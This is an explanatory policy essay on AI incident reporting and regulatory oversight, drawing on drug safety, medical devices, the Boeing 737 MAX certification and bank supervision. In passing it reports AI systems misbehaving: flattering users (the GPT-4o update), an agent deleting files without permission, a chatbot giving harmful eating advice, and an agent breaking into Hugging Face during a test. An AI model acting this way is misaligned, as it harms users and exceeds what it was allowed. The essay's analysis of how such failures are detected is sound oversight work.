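Volunteers were collecting reports of AI failures long before any of these laws. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, invites people to submit news reports. Editors check the submissions and group those about the same event. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024). A similar collection, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. It also includes "controversies" and classifies harm differently, so researchers can't easily combine the two. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. It also covers hazards, events that could have led to harm.

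All three depend on journalists, who rarely hear about a failure inside a company or about a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) think that the incidents reported in the media are probably a small fraction of the total.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm. Submissions to the AI Incident Database in mid-2023 ranged from a faked picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market, to a federal investigation into Tesla's driving software that covered at least 736 crashes. Incidents in the database become much more common after 2010, but some of that rise must reflect greater newspaper coverage of AI. These collections are more useful as a source of examples. A charity about to launch a health chatbot can read about Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders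 Association took down after it reportedly gave harmful advice on eating.

### Two American plans

In their paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Lee Dixon and Frase want the US government to combine three kinds of reports. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists could report anything they noticed. For instance, a bank would have to report that its software had wrongly refused thousands of loans, an engineer at the bank could report an error caught before it did harm, and a customer could complain about a strange refusal.

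They argue that each kind of reporting has weaknesses on its own. American healthcare has relied heavily on voluntary reports, so it misses incidents and collects data that researchers can't compare. Under their plan, a central authority would therefore set a minimum list of questions, which each agency could adapt to its own field. An independent body would investigate the worst incidents, and researchers would study how to collect technical details automatically.

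Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Croxton and colleagues proposed a smaller system, a voluntary hub for reporting hazards as well as incidents. A developer could then report a dangerous new ability before anybody misused it. The hub would probably be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works with companies but doesn't regulate them. This copies aviation, where NASA collects pilots' reports for the FAA. People could give their names only to the hub's staff, and the law would protect employees from retaliation. Companies that let the hub share anonymous versions of their reports would get better access to everyone else's.

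They estimate the cost at $10–25 million a year, based on the budgets of other programmes. That is at least as much as the Commerce Department's whole AI testing centre now gets.

The CSET plan would be better for finding patterns. Most American reports of drug side effects come through manufacturers, which must submit them. Volunteers also need a reason to take part. A pilot who reports a mistake can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the US has no federal AI regulator whose penalties a developer could avoid by doing the same. The hub could still be useful for near misses and warnings from employees, because it is hard to compel people to report what only they know.

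### Finding a signal in AI reports

To apply the statistics of drug safety to AI, analysts would need equivalents for the drug, the reaction and the number of users. The best equivalent for the drug is an exact version of a model with its settings and tools. The reaction would be a type of failure, such as deleting files without permission, defined the same way for every model. Counting tasks would be more useful than counting users, because one customer might ask a question a week while another runs an agent all night.

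Suppose a public database holds these reports on agents that write software, and the developer of one agent released a new version a week ago. The last column uses the reporting ratio from drug safety.

| | Reports of deleted files | All reports | Share | Ratio to other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's old version | 6 | 300 | 2% | 1 |
| The agent's new version | 4 | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| Both versions together | 10 | 320 | 3.1% | 1.6 |
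| All other agents | 300 | 15,000 | 2% | |

A common test for drugs requires at least three cases and a ratio of at least 2. The new version easily meets both thresholds, so somebody should investigate it. But if the reports give only the agent's name, analysts see only the third row, where the ratio of 1.6 is too low to prompt an investigation. Conversely, if a developer fixes a fault but keeps the name, old reports will make the repaired version look dangerous for months.

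Harm is also harder to detect when other companies build the model into their products. Suppose those 20 reports came from customers of ten software companies that had each built the new version into a product under their own brand. The four reports of deleted files might concern four different products, none of which would reach the minimum of three cases. A patient can read a drug's name on the packet, but someone using a bank's chatbot usually doesn't know which company made the model. Deployers would therefore have to put the model and version on every report, which they can only do if the developer tells them when it changes the model.

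Some AI use leaves no record. Anyone can run a downloaded model on their own computers, and its developer may never know whether people gave it a million tasks or a billion. If 50 people report the same failure, analysts can't say how often it happens. They can still compare the share of each model's reports that describe that failure, as they do for drugs and side-effects. But people who run their own models tend to be experts, who may report different things from ordinary customers.

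AI systems can interact, as drugs do. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, give the example of pricing algorithms at German fuel stations, which reacted to one another and pushed up prices without any agreement between their owners. They object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes that one system causes each incident. The draft is a bit more flexible, because its test is whether the harm would have happened without the system, and the answer could be no for two systems at once. The bigger difficulty is that each provider sees only its own system, which may seem to be working normally. A reporting form would need a space for listing the other AI systems involved, just as doctors list a patient's other medicines.

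### Complete logs and instant recall

AI developers can have much better data than drug companies. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can count every task and search the logs for a particular failure, whether or not anyone complained. In the example above, suppose the logs show that the old version wrongly deleted files in 40 of 2 million tasks, and the new version did so in 20 of 100,000. The rates are 20 and 200 per million tasks. Customers had reported only 10 of the 60 cases.

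Developers can also assign customers to the old or new version at random, which analysts of health records can't do with patients. This lets a developer run what is in effect a randomised trial on a small share of customers for a few days before releasing the new version to everyone.

A regulator could use this information without reading anyone's conversations. AI developers could search their own logs and return only totals, much as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system. But an auditor would need to check the totals, because the developers would be reporting on their own products.

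Logs record what a model did but often leave out what happened next. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the patient may fall ill a week later and not mention it to the chatbot. The developer's logs would then show a polite conversation and no sign of the illness. Analysts would need hospital records or doctors' reports to find that harm, so logs can't completely replace the older methods.

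In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, and the results suggested they liked it. Some expert testers had said something felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Users soon complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company had plenty of data, but it had measured whether people enjoyed the answers, which was a bad guide to whether the answers were good for them.

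The withdrawal was fast. A drug company that recalls a medicine has to contact pharmacies and patients, and some pills will stay in bathroom cabinets for years. A developer can replace a faulty model for all of its customers within a day or so, but it can't replace copies they have downloaded. Going back to an old version may also bring back faults that the new one fixed.

Since developers can act so quickly, the 15-day deadlines in Europe and California look too long. Serious drug reactions have the same deadline, but they usually affect patients one at a time. If the new version in the example handled a million tasks a day, it would wrongly delete files about 3,000 times in 15 days. New York's 72-hour deadline is more sensible, provided the first report can be short and incomplete, as Article 73 allows.

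### What reports on AI medical devices have found

Makers of medical devices have had to report failures to the FDA for decades, so there is already some experience of tracking harm from AI devices. David Lyell and colleagues studied 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described harm to a patient. In 82% of the reports, the problem came from the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image. Mistakes in how people used a device made up 7% of the reports, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. A developer that tested only its algorithm would miss both kinds of problem.

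Many reports are too vague to be of much use. Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on AI devices in 2024 and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108, but couldn't tell in another 148. Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded in 2025 that the FDA's reporting system was not good enough to assess their safety. The system was designed for hardware that breaks, and has no good way to record that a program has become less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed.

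Recalls are clearer evidence because the company has accepted that something is wrong. Branden Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a good reason to monitor new products especially closely.

A device for sinus surgery shows how hard the reports can be to interpret. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving the device before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. The reports were unconfirmed, and the company that now owns the device said there was no credible evidence that AI had caused any injuries. Surgeons may also have used it more often after the change. Without the number of operations before and after, nobody can tell whether the device became more dangerous.

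*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Act with European medical device law for software that looks for prostate cancer in scans. The AI Act is stronger on automatic logs and human oversight, but only device law requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious. Adding that rule to the AI Act would do more to reveal unknown harms than shortening the deadline for reporting serious incidents, because small failures are far more common than serious ones and often precede them.

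### Cost, lawsuits and secrets

Companies have three main objections to reporting more, and the first is the burden. Even the Commission warns in its draft guidance that authorities could receive a flow of reports that need no action. But the FDA already handles millions of reports a year, and an AI regulator could ask only for totals of minor failures, which a developer can produce automatically from its logs. Small deployers would find the work harder. Croxton and colleagues suggest a form that allows plenty of detail but requires very little, so that a dentist's office could report a problem in a few minutes.

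Companies also fear that a report will be used against them in court. The European code of practice addresses this by stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", but a voluntary code doesn't bind a judge. A law could keep the report out of lawsuits while leaving the original logs available to victims, as with accident investigations. Some companies would still hesitate, since a regulator can use a report to decide where to look. That is one reason to make reporting compulsory and to punish companies more severely for hiding an incident than for having one.

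The worry about revealing weaknesses is more serious. A detailed account of how somebody got a model to help with a cyberattack could teach others to do the same. Software companies usually fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, but AI developers may not know how to remove a weakness from a model completely. A government database of unfixed weaknesses would also attract spies.

Secrecy is justified for these reports, at least for a while. It is harder to justify for reports of an agent deleting files or a chatbot getting doses wrong, because customers need the warning and attackers learn little from it. Outside researchers have found harmful drug interactions by searching the individual reports that the FDA publishes. California's yearly summary will combine all the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so nobody outside the government will be able to use it to compare models.

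## Should one body license, monitor and investigate?

A regulator that receives reports of harm from a product it approved has to ask whether the approval was a mistake. The FDA faces this question about drugs, and bank supervisors face a similar one when a bank fails. In aviation, the question falls to the NTSB, which has no part in certifying aircraft.

The argument for separating licensing from monitoring is that officials who approved a drug may be slow to accept that it is dangerous if this means accepting that they misread a trial.

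One argument for a single body is that reviewers who have spent ten months on a drug's trials remember which results looked worrying, while an outsider has to start from the files. A single agency also has more influence over a company that will soon need its approval for another product. Finally, somebody has to weigh harm against benefit, and an office that looked only for harm could recommend withdrawing useful drugs without having to answer to the patients who needed them.

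### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Under a programme created in 2005, Boeing runs a unit of its own engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf. These engineers were supposed to handle routine items and leave anything new or critical to the agency. But according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

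MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both crashes, was new. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the engineers representing the FAA agreed to this. Four of these engineers knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, which the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

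The engineers often broke no rule by staying silent, because they had no duty to pass on what they knew. They were also in a difficult position. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA's own staff also made mistakes. In March 2016 they let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware that the company had just made the system more powerful. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787, and concludes that Boeing had captured its regulator. However, a panel appointed by the transport secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was a sound system that the FAA should keep and improve.

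After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and waited for Boeing to fix the software. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials expected the fix within months, so they thought the actual risk was much lower. The second crash came in March 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Those regulators had also approved the aircraft, but they had relied heavily on the FAA's work and so had less work of their own to defend.

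In 2014, the NTSB blamed the FAA as well as Boeing for a battery fire on a 787, because the FAA had missed the design flaw during certification. Yet two years later Boeing was doing most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Being separate from the FAA made it easier for the NTSB to criticise the agency, but didn't give it the power to change how the agency worked.

### What changed at Boeing and the FAA

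A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each engineer who acts on its behalf, and lets the agency fine managers who interfere with those engineers. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA can't delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress later added yearly training for the engineers, according to FAA testimony.

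The FAA also took back from Boeing the power to issue the final certificate for each finished aircraft, starting with the MAX in 2019 and then the 787 in 2022. Officials tried to return this power to Boeing in 2023. The transport department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on three inspections, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. The plan stalled in January 2024, when a panel blew off a MAX in flight.

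In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue the certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings about production quality in its own weeks and Boeing's, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates again.

This was an unusually direct test of whether a company can check itself, and the result is encouraging. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks, so it had a strong reason to be careful. The certificates also confirm only that Boeing built an aircraft to its approved design, and the original MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design.

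### The fight over the FDA's safety office

At the time of the Vioxx withdrawal, the FDA office that approved drugs also decided what to do about them once they were on sale. A separate drug safety office could only advise it. David Graham, who worked in the safety office, told the Senate that the division that had approved a drug treated it like its own child, and was usually the biggest obstacle to dealing with the drug's dangers. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the safety office's role in decisions was unclear, and that the office had had eight directors in ten years.

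Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Dodd proposed an independent centre for drug safety within the FDA, with its own power to act. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, disagreed. It wanted the same teams to follow a drug from its first trials onwards, and recommended that the FDA's approval and safety offices share authority over drugs already on sale. In 2007 the Senate rejected a similar plan for shared authority by one vote.

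Congress gave the FDA as a whole stronger powers that year but left the approval office in charge. The FDA had already set up a Drug Safety Oversight Board, which includes people from other government agencies but only gives advice. In 2009 the two offices signed an agreement to give the safety office more authority, but the Government Accountability Office found that the FDA had set no date for the transfer.

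The offices disagreed openly in 2010 about Avandia, a diabetes drug that seemed to cause heart attacks. The head of the safety office wanted to withdraw it and the head of the approval office wanted to keep it on sale. Their superior, Janet Woodcock, tightly restricted its use. European regulators suspended the drug the same day. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions, after researchers re-examined the main trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks.

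An independent safety office would probably have withdrawn Avandia, and later evidence suggests that this would have been too harsh. Withdrawal would not have been a disaster, since patients could take other diabetes drugs. The case also shows that two offices in one agency can disagree productively if each has to put its view in writing and someone above them decides.

The European Medicines Agency has made this arrangement more formal. Since 2012 one committee has assessed the safety of drugs on sale, while another recommends new drugs for approval. If the approval committee departs from the safety committee's advice, it must explain why. Having both committees in one agency keeps the knowledge and leverage together, and the duty to explain makes it harder for the people who approved a drug to ignore a warning about it.

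### Who pays the regulator?

Dividing the work among separate offices does less good if they all depend on the same companies for money. Drug companies' fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The fees sped up reviews, but until 2002 the FDA could not spend them on monitoring drugs after approval, and some limits on that spending lasted until 2007. The law also required the agency to keep up its non-fee spending on reviews, so it cut other work when money was tight.

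The evidence on safety is mixed. The Government Accountability Office calculated in 2002 that 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference too small to mean much. In a 2014 study that followed drugs for up to 16 years, Cassie Frank and colleagues found that about 27% of those approved after the fee law received a boxed warning or left the market, up from 21% before it. Some of that rise may come from a greater willingness to issue warnings. Neither study can separate the effect of the fees from that of the deadlines that came with them. Daniel Carpenter's finding that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems suggests that the deadlines did more of the harm.

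A worse example comes from banking, where the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings institutions, which could often change regulator by changing their charter. One of them, Washington Mutual, paid 12% to 15% of the agency's budget. Examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems there, but their superiors took little action before the bank collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Congress later abolished the agency. An AI regulator funded equally by six developers would get about 17% of its money from each. Congress would need to set the levy by law and make sure that developers could not switch to a more lenient regulator.

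Examiners who apply the same rules can reach different judgments depending on who employs them. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn, and reported in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. They attributed the gap mainly to state officials' concern for the local economy and partly to state agencies having fewer resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The study is a reason to be cautious about housing an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

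### A new AI agency or the existing regulators?

Tutt wanted a new agency because it could offer uniform national rules, expert judgement and some distance from politics. The case for uniform rules is stronger now that states set different deadlines for reporting incidents. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models and could revoke their licences, in testimony quoted by the AI Now Institute. The institute is undecided because review before release would put the burden on companies, but could also become "check-box certification" and distract officials from using the powers they already have.

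O'Brien (2022), in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?*, argues against creating one. Amazon alone works in retail, banking and healthcare, each of which has its own regulators, and those regulators would have to coordinate with the new agency too. O'Brien proposes hiring technical staff at existing agencies instead, and cites the NTSB's inquiry into the Uber crash in Tempe, where investigators found the software flaw without help from a digital regulator. Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* similarly proposes letting existing agencies subpoena information about algorithms and write rules for the most important ones in their fields.

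Maryland Today reported that Shneiderman has also asked whether existing agencies could do the job. At a panel discussion reported by Broadband Breakfast, he said the work would take 50 years and "lots of players". Other participants thought existing agencies knew their own fields well, but agreed that a dedicated agency could review systems before release.

Sector regulators could license, monitor and investigate AI built for a single purpose. AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* notes that they already have authority over particular uses. But O'Brien was writing before ChatGPT, and the argument works less well for general-purpose models. For example, no sector regulator was responsible for the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

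| | New AI agency | Existing regulators | Existing regulators plus a small investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model before release | One expert body reviews it | No agency is clearly responsible | No agency is clearly responsible |
| AI in a hospital or a car | The agency may duplicate the work of the FDA or NHTSA | A regulator that knows the field | A regulator that knows the field |
| A serious failure | The agency may have to investigate its own decision | Each regulator sees its own part | One team can follow the failure across companies and sectors |

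The best arrangement would combine parts of bank supervision, drug licensing and accident investigation. One office would examine frontier developers and make any licensing decisions, because both jobs require the same knowledge of the same few companies. Sector regulators would remain responsible for the uses of AI they already oversee. A separate investigator would study serious failures, including the regulators' part in them. Its staff could be small. If a major inquiry took ten people six months, 30 people could complete six a year. Congress should create the investigator first, since it can do so without settling whether models need licences.

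### Lessons from other countries and other sectors

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) looked at British regulators of medicines, transport, energy, finance and other essential services. All had legal powers, and none of these sectors relied on voluntary standards alone. In 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority had about 1,270 staff and £140 million a year, and the nuclear regulator had 671 staff and £90 million. By comparison, Britain had committed a one-off £100 million over 18 months to its AI taskforce. Nuclear power is probably the closest parallel, because its regulator also examines a few sites in great depth.

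The institute also recommended an independent adviser modelled on Britain's Climate Change Committee, which answers to Parliament and comments on government policy. Such a body could warn that an AI regulator was falling behind, and it would have no licensing decisions of its own to defend.

In a September 2026 paper on governing AI models while they are in use, Ansari draws a stricter lesson from aviation, which is that operators, regulators and investigators must be separate, or companies will suppress reports and regulators will politicise them. Ansari also compares finance, drug monitoring and aviation with four international AI bodies that Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023. The four bodies would, respectively, build scientific agreement, set and monitor standards, spread access to AI, and run joint safety research. Ansari finds that none of them cleanly matches any of the three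 precedents, and infers that how to design the institutions is still an open question.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison made only in passing. The example from finance is the system against money laundering, in which banks check customers and report suspicious payments, so it is not evidence about bank supervision. The mismatch with aviation is also smaller than it seems, because the proposed standards body resembles the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that maintains the rules for investigating crashes and normally leaves investigations to national agencies.

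Ansari's ratings of 20 technical controls, such as identity checks and off-switches, are more useful for dividing up the work. Ansari rates seven as possible main tools for a national regulator, ten for the cloud companies that run models for customers, and only one for an industry regulating itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that a regulator should give cloud companies duties like those banks have under money-laundering law. Those duties would not reach people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

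### Where would the staff come from?

Every extra body needs AI specialists, who are already scarce. If ten sector regulators each hired 20, they would need 200 people, many of whom would answer the same questions about the same few models. A shared technical team could serve all ten with far fewer people. A separate investigator would still need its own core staff, because people who had advised on an approval could not credibly investigate it.

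Congress lets the bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than most of the civil service, and it could do the same for AI regulators. Agencies could also borrow university researchers for a year or two and recruit security specialists from other parts of government. O'Brien notes that many agencies already rely on outside technology committees, but that these often include executives from the companies the agencies regulate. People who used to work for AI developers would be valuable if they stayed away from their old employer's cases for a few years. Some of the work also needs other skills, and Stuart Russell and two co-authors wanted psychologists and sociologists to work alongside the programmers, in a proposal quoted by the AI Now Institute.

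Even a well-paid regulator would have far fewer experts than the industry. The FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, by View from the Wing's count. AI developers will therefore run most of the tests on their own models, whatever the law says, and the internal safety teams promised under the White House Accord will, much like Boeing's engineers, be checking their own employer's product. The regulator should itself choose which tests to repeat, starting with those of new abilities. The law should also require members of those teams to tell the regulator about a dangerous result, even if their managers disagree.
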